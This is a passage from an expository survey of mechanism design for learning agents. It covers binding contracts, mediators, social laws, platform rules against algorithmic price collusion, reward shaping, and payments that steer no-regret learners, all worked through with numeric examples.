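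When the goods are private, a double auction wastes less as the number of traders grows, so this theorem matters little to the operator of a busy marketplace. It matters more to a designer allocating something only a few agents want, such as a licence, because the designer cannot rely on resale to correct a bad first allocation.

### When the designer can inspect the agents

Economists worked out these limits for people, whose effort and wishes are hard to observe. Software can be easier to inspect. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention an administrator that runs users' programs and cannot alter them, but can verify exactly what they contain, including how they randomise.

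Some of the limits then disappear. Holmstrom's theorem no longer applies once the designer can log each agent's effort. If the designer pays 1 per unit of effort, every agent works at the ideal level, and the four payments add up to the output of 4. Reading each agent's program as well could eliminate monitoring errors, but only if the code reveals what the agent will do. The code of a large trained network often doesn't, so the designer may have to run a copy in test situations and accept some errors.

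Perfect inspection does not remove an agent's greed, however. A designer that can offer only bonuses still pays 2 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because knowing exactly why an agent would defect does not make defecting less profitable.

Hidden values are the hardest case. If the buying and selling programs' own reward functions state what the object is worth to each, the designer can read both values and order a trade halfway between them, without Groves payments or a subsidy. But when a program acts for a principal, the principal chooses the number in the code. A seller to whom the object is worth 0.4 can write 0.52 into its program, just as it would have asked 0.52 in the double auction. The program then accurately reports a value that the seller has misstated, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to the principals instead.

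## Changing structure and constraints

A designer with little or no money can still enforce agreements that agents make with each other, offer to act on their behalf, remove some of their options, or choose which agents customers see. These methods require powers that nobody has in Hobbes's state of nature.

### Binding contracts

In the game Cleanup, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues also used to test inequity aversion, agents earn reward by picking apples. The apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, but waste keeps building up in the river, and an agent has to leave the orchard to remove it. Cleaning carries no penalty, but the others pick apples in the meantime. Each agent earns the most by staying in the orchard while somebody else cleans, but if they all stay there, the apples stop growing.

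Suppose one agent loses 2 apples by cleaning and another gains 10 as a result. Any payment between 2 and 10 apples would leave both better off, but neither can rely on the other to keep the bargain. If the cleaner goes first, the other agent already has its apples and so has no reason to pay. If the other agent pays first, the cleaner can take the payment and go back to the orchard without cleaning.

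Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, supply the missing enforcement. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract stating how much reward will pass between the agents in which circumstances. If the others accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically; otherwise, everyone plays the original game. The transfers only move reward between agents, so the designer doesn't have to supply any. The program also enforced Long's binding vote, but there three players could bind a fourth without its agreement.

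Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with such contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible sum of rewards. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain best replies from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats. The theorem's main conditions are that everyone can observe the full state of the game and that the agents have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, including some with transfers large enough to deter any breach.

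We can reason backwards from the end of the game. Suppose the agent that wants apples offers to pay the other agent slightly more than 2 for cleaning and to charge it 3 for failing to clean. Once the other agent has signed, it does better by cleaning. It also ends up slightly better off than without a contract, so it signs. The proposer keeps almost 8. In general, a proposer receives the group's total minus what the others need to accept, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. An outcome with a lower total can't be an equilibrium, because the proposer could do better with a different offer.

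The proposer also takes nearly all the gains. If the cleaner makes the offer instead, it can ask for almost 10. The gains sum to 8 either way, but one agent's gain is close to zero. A payment of 6 would give each agent 4. A designer who cares about the worse-off agent therefore has to choose the proposer carefully or limit what it may propose.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to games in which agents see only part of what is happening. Richer sets of contracts still lead to higher welfare in equilibrium, but they give learners more to explore. Agents can try many values of a single number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed, but they could never try every contract that sets a separate payment for each action in each situation.

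Learners also cannot tell what a contract is worth until they know how to play under it. An agent that signs a good cleaning contract before it has learned to clean will probably end up worse off. Haupt and colleagues therefore have agents practise under many contracts before they learn which ones to propose and accept. Contracts helped self-interested learners cooperate in one-move dilemmas and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources, with up to eight agents in the earlier experiments. However, the researchers had chosen contract types that suited each game, so the results are weaker evidence about whether contracts would help agents that must work out for themselves what a contract should cover.

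Outside a simulation, the designer has to act as a court that sees every relevant action and can take reward from unwilling agents. A marketplace operator that holds its traders' deposits can do this, but companies without a common court may have nobody to fill this role.

A court that enforces every contract would also enforce harmful ones. If only the two selling programs in the earlier collusion example can sign contracts, they will sign one to keep prices high at the buyers' expense. The theorem will still hold, because it concerns only the total payoff of the agents in the game. The designer must either include the buyers or refuse to enforce such agreements, as courts do with price-fixing.

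### Mediators that agents may refuse

Under a contract, agents choose their own moves and make any transfers they owe afterwards. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) lets agents hand their moves to a mediator, a program that plays for all those that commit to it. Any agent can refuse and play for itself, but one that commits must let the mediator control its moves until its next chance to decide.

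The first test is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 7 and the other loses 5. The mediator plays for any agent that commits, cooperating if both have committed and defecting if only one has. Committing is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 0 when the other agent also commits. Without the mediator, the learners cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, each committed in about 96% of games, and the mediator learned to cooperate for them almost every time both committed.

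With more than two agents, some can stay out and still benefit from the others' cooperation. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 to a fund, which the rules double and divide equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that always contributes for two committed agents therefore gives the third a reason not to commit.

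To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues place two constraints on the mediator. Let $V_i(C)$ be the reward that agent $i$ can expect when the agents in group $C$ have committed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[V_i(C)] \ge \mathbb{E}\,[V_i(C \setminus \{i\})] \ \text{ if } i \in C, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[V_i(C \cup \{i\})] \ge \mathbb{E}\,[V_i(C)] \ \text{ if } i \notin C$$

The first constraint requires that agents that commit do at least as well as they would by staying out, and the second that agents that stay out do no better than they would by committing. Both hold on average, because an agent decides before it knows who else will commit. In the three-agent game, if the mediator contributes with probability $p$ when only two agents have committed, the third agent expects a payoff of $4p/3$ from staying out and 1 from committing. It therefore has no reason to stay out as long as $p$ is at most 3/4.

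During training, the mediator's reward is the total reward of the committed agents plus a weighted term for each constraint. The weight on a constraint grows while the mediator violates it. In effect, the mediator gives extra weight to the rewards of members who would otherwise leave and learns to withhold benefits from outsiders. Ivanov and colleagues say that this is not punishment, since the mediator only cooperates less often when the group is incomplete. It does lower the committed agents' expected rewards, however. With $p$ at 3/4, two committed agents expect 1/4 each instead of 1/3.

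The mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.774 for two agents, close to the ideal 0.75. The table compares it with an unconstrained mediator that maximised the committed agents' total reward. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
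| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The 0.652 is close to two-thirds, the share of the best total that three agents reach when one of them free-rides. In the two larger groups, each contribution returns only 0.2 to each agent, so a committed group gains from contributing only if it has more than five members. Without constraints, too few agents committed for the group to gain.

In the next experiment, the game lasted ten turns, and gains built up from one turn to the next. With three agents, the constrained mediator reached only 0.478 when agents could leave after any turn, but 0.986 when they had to commit for all ten. Even the unconstrained mediator reached 0.963 with the longer commitment. A designer can therefore get more cooperation by giving agents fewer chances to leave, but an agent that joins a bad mediator is then stuck with it for longer.

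Voluntary participation can also put the highest total out of reach. In another game, mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and leaves the second with nothing. The unconstrained mediator aimed for the total of 5, so the second agent refused to commit and both ended up with 1. With willing agents, a mediator can reach a total of at most 4.5, by choosing cooperation half the time and sacrifice the other half. The trained mediator reached about 4.35, which is 94% of the way from the mutual-defection total of 2 to 4.5, but only 78% of the way to 5.

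Ivanov and colleagues call mediators fair because agents who commit to them get at least what they would get alone. That is a low standard in this game, since the voluntary arrangement with the highest total reward raises the first agent's expected reward from 1 to 3.5 but leaves the second agent's at 1.

The designer has to supply a mediator, a program that agents trust to play for them, and in this method the mediator also needs access to every agent's observations and rewards during training. Agents that leave together could still defeat the mediator, because the constraints cover only one agent leaving at a time. The experiments show that a mediator can get agents to consent, but they used small games whose best outcomes were easy to find, so they don't show that it could also discover good policies in a complicated world.

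### Laws that remove actions

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, resolve conflicts before the agents start by using social laws, which forbid certain actions in certain situations. Warehouse robots that must all keep to the right, for example, do not have to negotiate each time two of them meet. The law should be strict enough to prevent collisions but still leave every robot a way to reach its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so the designer of a large system may have to settle for one that merely works well.

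A law can replace a payment. In the earlier example of two driverless cars, both chose the motorway and got 3 each, although taking turns would have given them an average of 4. A law could reserve the motorway for the car with the lower number plate on odd dates and for the other car on even dates. The cars would then average 4 from the first day, without anyone collecting a toll or the cars having to learn about penalties.

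Agents have no say in a social law and can choose only among the actions it permits. This is a drawback when the designer knows less than they do. Suppose a large catch always does 3 units of damage to other fishing crews. It earns the crew that makes it 2 units on four days out of five and 8 on the fifth. Without a rule, the crew makes a large catch every day, gaining 16 and doing 15 of damage over the five days, for a net benefit of 1. A ban reduces this to 0. A charge of 3 per large catch leads the crew to make one only on the fifth day, for a net benefit of 5. A ban that exempted the fifth day would do as well, but perhaps only the crew knows which day that is.

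Bans are also better at preventing harm than at producing effort. A designer can remove the beam from Gathering, but agents in Cleanup that are forbidden to enter the orchard on certain days could stand beside the river instead of cleaning it. A ban covers only the actions the designer thought of, which is a serious limit for language-model agents that can look for another route to the same result.

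### Display rules for sellers' algorithms

In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study whether an online marketplace can keep prices down by choosing which sellers its customers see, when the sellers' programs might learn to collude. The platform shows sellers with lower prices to more people, which requires little information. It does not set prices or pay sellers to keep them low.

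Under the simpler rule, the platform shows customers only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers. If the sellers compete, they cut prices to cost, since a hidden seller earns nothing. Customers have fewer products to choose from, but they gain overall as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the sellers.

If the sellers can sustain full collusion, the rule harms customers no matter how many products it hides. A cartel sets prices as a single owner of all the visible products would. With fewer products on show, a price cut on one takes fewer sales from the others, so the cartel lowers prices slightly, but not enough to make up for the lost variety.

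The stronger rule also takes past prices into account. The platform shows only the cheapest seller, which then keeps the display slot until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose three colluding sellers earn 12 per period between them and take turns in the slot, for an average of 4 each, and the margin is wide enough for a seller to keep the slot for good at a price that earns it 5. Any of the three could undercut the others slightly at the start, win the slot and earn at least 5 per period. To prevent this, the cartel would have to offer each seller at least 5, or 15 in total, but it has only 12. The argument holds even for extremely patient sellers, whose patience would normally help them collude.

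Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in a working paper with the same title, simulated two Q-learning sellers to find out what learning programs do. Each seller had a cost of 1 per item and chose among 15 prices between 1 and 2.1, based on both sellers' prices in the previous period. The researchers ran every setting 1,000 times, stopping each run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The table gives the results when customers see both sellers, and the effect of showing each customer only one seller, almost always the cheaper.

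| How much the products differ | Competitive price | Price under full collusion | Price the programs learned | Learned price under the simpler rule | Effect of the rule on consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.682 | about 1.56 | −7% |
| Less | 1.100 | 1.893 | 1.737 | about 1.60 | +35% |

Without being told to collude, the programs settled on prices 46% of the way from the competitive price to the collusive one when the products differed more, and 80% of the way when they differed less. The simpler rule would have driven competing sellers' prices down to 1, but it lowered the programs' prices by only 7% or 8%. Customers still gained when the products were similar, because they lost little by seeing only one product.

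The result also depends on how the programs learn. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 70% of customers seeing a single seller. Customers gained in about 83% of the combinations when the products were similar, but in only 13% when the products differed more. So a platform that doesn't know which algorithms its sellers use can't be sure the simpler rule will help.

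The stronger rule lowered prices much further, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. According to the published article, such rules work because they stop programs from taking turns and splitting the profits. The evidence comes from simple programs with equal costs on a single platform they could not leave, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real marketplaces.

The stronger rule protects whoever holds the slot, which can keep out a better seller. If the holder charges 1 and the margin is 0.5, a newcomer with costs of 0.6 would have to sell at a loss to displace it. In the *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023), Johnson and colleagues consider a version in which the platform occasionally cancels the advantage at random. Prices still fall to cost if the margin is wide enough and cancellations are rare enough, but rare cancellations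 also mean a long wait for the newcomer.

Showing several sellers at once would restore some variety but make collusion easier to sustain. The supplement proves that prices still fall to cost if the number of sellers is large compared with the number on display. With two visible sellers and the simulation's values for the more varied products, that condition requires nearly 6,000 sellers. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary.

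Whether a platform gains from lower prices depends on how it charges its sellers. Suppose it sells 40 items at a price of 2 or 70 items at a price of 1. If it takes 10% of revenue, it earns 8 at the high price and 7 at the low one. If it charges 0.1 per item, it earns 4 at the high price and 7 at the low one, so it gains from the lower price. Johnson and colleagues find that when sellers fully collude, the simpler rule always reduces the income of a platform that takes a share of revenue, because both prices and sales fall. The stronger rule can raise that income if collusion has pushed prices above the level that brings in the most revenue.

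Other platform tools can leave consumers worse off. Hickok (2024) studies platforms that use their private information about demand to recommend prices to sellers. In his simulations with pricing algorithms, the recommendations reduced average consumer surplus by 31%.

### Writing the agents' objectives

Contracts, mediators, laws and display rules all leave each agent's objective alone. A designer who trains the agents can also rewrite what they maximise. One method is the difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed. As in the earlier comparison with auction charges, it subtracts the result the group would have had if the agent had taken a default action. Suppose that three agents each choose between cleaning and picking apples in a small version of Cleanup:

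| Number cleaning | Total apples picked | Apples for each picker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | – |

If each agent maximises its own apples, nobody cleans, because a lone cleaner gets nothing and could get 1 by returning to the orchard. With picking apples as the default action, the first cleaner's difference reward is $12 - 3 = 9$. A second cleaner would get $9 - 12 = -3$, and an agent that picks apples always gets 0. One agent therefore learns to clean and the other two to pick, which gives the highest total.

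Rewarding every agent with the total of 12 would create the same incentives, but learning would be harder in a large group. Suppose 100 agents each add 1 to the total about half the time, at random. The contributions of the other 99 typically vary by about 5 from one round to the next, which makes it hard for an agent to detect the 1 that depends on its own choice. The difference reward removes the others' contributions and leaves only that 1. To use it, the designer must work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This is easy with a formula for the total, but much harder when one agent's move alters everything that follows.

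Reward sharing is simpler. Each agent learns from a mixture of its own reward and the others' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, suppose each player's program weights its own reward by $1 - s$ and the other player's by $s$. Greed is then $4(1-s) - 3 = 1 - 4s$, and fear is also $1 - 4s$, so cooperation is the better choice whenever $s$ is above a quarter.

Ivanov and colleagues object that much of the research on cooperation in multi-agent learning takes this route. The resulting agents give up their own goals for the good of the group, so selfish agents can exploit them. Suppose both players' programs use a share of 30%, and one owner secretly retrains its program to maximise only its own reward. The retrained program defects. The other program still scores $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it keeps cooperating. Its owner gets 0,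 and the owner who cheated gets 4.

Such agents are self-interested only in the sense that each maximises its own reward, which now includes the other agents' rewards. This hardly matters to a company that owns every robot in a warehouse, because it collects the whole result and loses nothing when one robot cleans while the others pick, provided that no outside robots can exploit the arrangement. Ivanov and colleagues' own example is self-driving vehicles on public roads, where a designer can set the vehicles' rewards but not those of the people who use them.

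Agents with different owners can adopt reward sharing if the owners exchange real earnings and someone enforces the exchange. Suppose each owner in the Prisoner's Dilemma must give the other 30% of its program's earnings. An owner whose program defects against a cooperator then keeps 2.8, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The cooperator's owner receives 1.2, more than the 1 it would get if both defected. An owner no longer gains by retraining its program to be selfish, because the exchange has changed the owner's own interests.

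Difference rewards need a similar arrangement, because the agent that cleans the river brings home no apples and its owner would soon send it back to the orchard. If the two pickers each give the cleaner 2 of their 6 apples, all three owners get 4. The owners then have a reason to keep the arrangement, but they need a contract and somebody to enforce it.

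## Allowing for how the agents learn

Even when good behaviour is an equilibrium under some set of rules, agents that learn by trial and error may fail to reach it. They can keep cycling between behaviours, settle at a different equilibrium, or learn too slowly to reach the good one in practice.

An invented example shows how much the timing of a payment can matter. Suppose that a program in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and keeps moving the number $\theta$ in whichever direction raises its expected reward. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so a bonus of $b$ for cooperating changes the balance to $b - 1$, and the parameter moves at the rate

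$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)(b-1)$$

At $p = 0.25$, where Baumann and colleagues' learners began, this is $0.1875(b-1)$. At $p = 0.01$ it is $0.0099(b-1)$, about nineteen times slower, because a program that almost never cooperates almost never receives the bonus. With a bonus of 2, the program takes about 5 units of time to get from 0.25 to 0.5, but about 108 units to get there from 0.01. Without a bonus, it falls from 0.25 to 0.01 in about 103 units. A designer who waited that long would need a bonus of about 20 to match the speed that a bonus of 2 would have produced at the start.

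Learners can also reach a worse equilibrium when a better one exists. The two learners in Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt settled on mutual defection, although mutual cooperation was also an equilibrium. Groves payments have a similar weakness. If all three agents in the earlier bridge example report zero, none of them gains by securing the bridge alone, because it would pay 9 for a bridge worth at most 5 to it.

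Cycling can cancel the benefit of even a correct toll. Suppose all drivers in the earlier road network take whichever road was quicker the day before, counting the toll as extra travel time. If they start on the tolled road, the journey and toll together amount to two hours, so the next day they all take the other road, which always takes an hour. The tolled road is then empty and its toll falls to zero, so the day after that they all return. On average half the traffic uses each road, which is the efficient split, but every journey takes an hour, compared with an average of 45 minutes under a steady split.

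Averages can hide such failures in more sophisticated learners too. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) describes a common family of learning methods as useful when long-run average performance matters, but less satisfactory when the agents' strategies must settle. Researchers have modified these methods so that strategies do settle, but a marketplace operator can't apply the modifications because it doesn't control the agents' internal algorithms.

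### Mechanisms that learners can find

The toll works if drivers adjust gradually. If a tenth of the drivers on the more expensive road switch each day, traffic soon stays within about three percentage points of an even split. With a share $x$ of the traffic on the tolled road, total travel time is $x^2 + (1 - x)$, which changes at the rate $2x - 1$ as drivers move onto that road. A toll of $x$ makes the tolled road cost $2x - 1$ more than the other, counting both travel time and toll. Total travel time therefore falls whenever a few drivers move to the cheaper road, and because its only low point is an even split, drivers approach that split wherever they start.

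*Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (William Sandholm, 2002) builds a general theory on this property. Evolutionary implementation requires that people who gradually switch to choices that are better for them reach the efficient pattern from any starting point. The planner bases each toll on current traffic, and so must know how congestion causes delay but not how much drivers value their trips. The theory covers many ways of learning, but not the all-at-once switching described above. It also assumes congestion, meaning that each extra user makes a choice less attractive to the others. It therefore does not help in a Stag Hunt, because cooperation there becomes more attractive as more people cooperate.

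Another option is to design a supermodular game, in which an increase in one player's action raises what the others gain by increasing theirs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that a broad class of learning rules leads players of such games into the range between the lowest and highest equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, they reach it.

Suppose two agents choose numbers between 0 and 10, and each one's best reply is 2 plus half of the other's last choice. Starting from 0, they choose 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approach the equilibrium at 4. Now suppose the best reply is 10 minus 1.5 times the other's last choice. The equilibrium is still 4, but agents that start at 3 move to 5.5, then 1.75, then about 7.4, and end up jumping between 0 and 10.

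Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested the idea on human subjects in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, using a mechanism for dealing with harm that one party does to another. The game becomes supermodular once one of the mechanism's parameters passes a threshold. Play converged much better when the parameter was at or slightly below the threshold than when it was far below. Raising it far above the threshold brought no significant further improvement. A designer can therefore aim for roughly the threshold value.

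In *Learning dynamics for mechanism design*, Healy (2006) had groups of people repeatedly play five mechanisms for funding a public good. A simple model in which each person gives the best reply to what the others did in recent rounds fitted their behaviour well. One of the five, Walker's mechanism, has an equilibrium that is efficient but unstable when players keep giving best replies. Simulating Healy's model takes little computation, so a designer can use it to reject unstable mechanisms like Walker's before anyone plays them. The same check works for software agents if the designer simulates their likely learning methods instead.

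### Steering no-regret learners

A designer that does not know how the agents learn needs a guarantee that holds for many learning methods. Researchers often get one by assuming that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much less total reward it earns than it would have earned by playing the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, every round. Typical no-regret methods keep this total to around $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

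Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask whether a mediator can lead such agents to a better equilibrium without paying them much. They first show that without payments, learners in a version of the Stag Hunt ended at the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points, and reached the better one only when they began near it.

Their scheme extends the costless promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the target is an equilibrium in which each agent takes one definite action. In each round, the mediator pays agent $i$

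$$\begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if every agent plays the target} \\ 1+\alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ does but some other agent does not} \\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ does not} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small bonus. The payment of 1 makes up for anything the agent could lose because somebody else departed from the plan. When nobody else departs, the target action is already a best reply, because the target is an equilibrium. The target action is therefore better than any other by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do.

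Each departure from the target thus adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret, so an agent whose regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$ can depart in at most $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ rounds. A larger bonus reduces departures but costs more in every round when everyone complies. Setting $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$ balances these two effects. The table shows the calculation for two agents.

| Rounds | Bonus α | Share of rounds in which an agent departs, at most | Average payment to an agent per round, at most | Total payment to an agent, at most |
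|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 10% | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | about 63,000 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 1% | 0.02 | 2 million |

The average payment shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that no scheme with a fixed total budget can guarantee success. For a budget of 10, they construct learners that keep their regret within the usual limits but play the worse of two equilibria in all but 120 rounds, however long the game lasts. After an opening stretch, these learners leave the worse equilibrium only in rounds when the mediator's combined payment to them exceeds one half, and the budget can cover at most 20 such rounds.

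Such learners are a worst case, and a designer who knows more about the agents may need only a fixed sum. In Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the designer would have to pay the two players only until both cooperated more than half the time. After that, they would keep cooperating without payments.

The scheme's main limitation is that the target must be an equilibrium without payments. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not such an equilibrium, so the designer has to keep paying to maintain it. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) finds a similar limitation in games where the designer must commit to its signals and payments before it sees the state of the world. Steering that works in every such game requires payments that do not shrink.

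For some targets, the mediator must also give advice. In Chicken, it could toss a coin each round and tell one player to give way and the other to go ahead. Each player does best by following the advice if the other does, and each averages 2.75. Payments alone cannot guarantee this kind of coordinated behaviour, or even an equilibrium in which players randomise independently. When the mediator gives advice, Zhang and colleagues treat following it as the target action, and the same method applies.

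Games with many steps are harder to steer, because the mediator usually sees what happened but not what the agents would have done in situations that never arose. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the only situation where the mediator can reward a lone cooperator without also paying everyone in the good equilibrium comes up very rarely. The reward must therefore be large to matter, and the size needed grows with the number of players, so no fixed cap on payments works for every such game. Steering is possible again if the cap can rise with the length of play, but the guaranteed limit on average payments then falls only in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$. Halving that limit takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times in one-step games. In the experiments, though, payments capped at 8 or less were enough in most of the games tested.

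### When the designer does not know what the agents want

To set these payments, the mediator must know the agents' rewards. If it doesn't, it could try different payments and see which ones change an agent's choice, but that choice also depends on past payments, which makes the test unreliable. Suppose a learner keeps a running total of what each of two actions would have earned and favors the one with the higher total. If action B has been better by 0.2 for 1,000 rounds, it leads by 200. If new payments then make action A better by 0.1, A needs 2,000 rounds to catch up. A mediator that watched only the first few hundred would wrongly conclude that the new payments hadn't made A better.

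Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, avoid the problem by making the designer the agent's opponent. The designer adjusts payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent learns to maximize it. They reach a balance when the payments cancel the agent's preferences. If A is worth 0.7 to the agent and B is worth 0.4, the average payment ends up 0.3 higher for B than for A, so the designer learns how much more the agent values A. Measuring preferences ten times more precisely takes about 100 times as many rounds.

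A designer who allows for how the agents learn can steer them. The method lets the designer keep paying the agents if the payments are worth their cost, as they can be in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend this work to games with many steps in which the designer sees only the final outcome and the moves that led to it. During play, their algorithm learns the agents' preferences, computes the best equilibrium and steers towards it. Average payments still shrink towards zero, in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$ apart from slower-changing factors. The guarantee requires agents to have no regret within each "context", a label that the designer shows them before play, and to learn separately for each label. It therefore doesn't cover a program that carries lessons from one label to another.

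*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* adds externalities, which are effects of an agent's actions on someone else's reward. A single agent acts on the environment, and a principal that bears some of the consequences can pay it to act differently. Both learn. In the first phase, the principal offers fixed payments over batches of episodes to estimate the smallest payment that makes the agent take each action. In the second, it uses these estimates to pay for the actions that leave it best off after the payment.

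Those purchases also raise the combined welfare of the principal and the agent. If a detour costs the agent 2 and saves the principal 5 in pollution damage, the principal pays the agent 2 and comes out 3 ahead. The agent breaks even, so their combined welfare also rises by 3. If the detour saves only 1, the principal would lose 1 by buying it, and their combined welfare would fall by 1. These totals exclude the effects on anyone else who breathes the pollution.

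By the theorem, the average welfare loss tends to zero if the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and every situation keeps recurring. However, the search for minimum payments is vulnerable to the problem that Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe, because an agent can meet a limit on regret over the whole run while responding slowly in particular batches. The accompanying simulation doesn't test this because it includes neither phase of the mechanism. It offered one Q-learner a fixed subsidy for taking the detour, which raised welfare and reduced pollution.

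Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, study a planner that charges each agent a rate per unit of some activity. Suppose an agent uses 5 units when the rate is 1 and 3 units when it is 3. If its response is linear, a rate of 2 will bring its use to 4. The planner alternates between setting random rates to learn about the agents and setting rates based on its current estimates. The planner's regret is the sum of the squared distances between what the agents do and what the planner wants, and its average tends to zero.

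In that model, an agent's costs do not depend on what others do. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for this dependence, as with pollution that crosses borders and builds up over time. The planner taxes some agents and subsidises others so that its average net budget also approaches zero. These results require more of the agents than the steering results do.

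| Work | What the agents must do | What the designer knows or sees |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues | Have no regret | The agents' rewards and, in one-step games, their actions |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Have no regret under each signal | Actions, but not rewards |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | Have no regret in each context, with separate learning records | The structure of the game and the outcomes |
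| *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* | A single agent keeps its regret low for any series of payments | The agent's actions and the principal's own rewards |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Give the best reply at once, with costs that do not depend on others | The general form of the costs, and noisy data on responses |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Play the only equilibrium in every season | How the environment changes, and noisy data on behaviour |

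An immediate best reply is a lot to assume of programs that learn by trial and error. Having no regret is a weaker assumption, but simple Q-learners may not satisfy it either, particularly if they keep exploring at a constant rate. A designer who knows the rewards can check this by calculating each agent's regret from the logs.

### Agents that manipulate an adaptive designer

The main objection to adaptive payments is that an agent may foresee how the designer will respond and misbehave now to get better terms later. Suppose an agent benefits from cooperating at any bonus above 1. The designer tests offers of up to 3 for 100 rounds, then fixes the lowest bonus that worked for another 1,000 rounds. If the agent accepts every offer above 1, the fixed bonus will be just above 1 and the agent will gain almost nothing from it. If it refuses everything below 3, it gives up at most 200 during the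 test and then gains 2,000 over the remaining rounds.

Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned by taking a fixed action in response to the same series of offers. It doesn't account for how different behaviour would have changed those offers, so an agent can have low regret here without having found its most profitable behaviour. The compliant agent has almost no regret and earns almost nothing, while the manipulator has regret of up to 200 and ends up at least 1,800 better off. The guarantees for no-regret learners don't cover an agent that accepts regret now in exchange for better offers later.

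*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) presents a mechanism for an agent of this kind. The agent has private information, which it may misreport, and the principal sees only the reports and its own rewards. The principal waits before using what it learns, so the agent benefits later from a misleading report and values that benefit less. Suppose a lie lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and brings better terms worth 5 when they begin. If the agent gives each round 90% of the weight of the one before, a delay of 16 rounds makes the lie a net loss. At 99%, the delay must be 161 rounds.

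With this delay, the agent behaves almost as if only the present mattered, and the principal's total loss from having to learn grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. This is a strong result given how little the principal sees, but it covers only one agent and requires that agent to discount the future. A company that will use the same marketplace for years may discount very little. Delay also slows the designer's response when an agent's costs really change.

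A designer with many similar agents could instead base each agent's terms on how the others behave. No agent could then improve its own terms by refusing an offer, although a group could still agree to refuse together.

The agents' owners may also change the game. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies owners who let their no-regret agents pay one another depending on how those agents act. It calls a game stable if offering no payments is an equilibrium among the owners. In a game that isn't stable, owners may add their own payments and lead the agents to a different outcome from the one a designer saw when testing payments on agents whose owners couldn't do this.

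### Alignment by a participant

One participant can also use its influence over another learner to produce cooperation. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) train one agent, the "enforcer", to find a strategy that ties the two players' long-run rewards together. If the strategy keeps those rewards equal, a selfish opponent can raise its own reward only by raising the enforcer's too.

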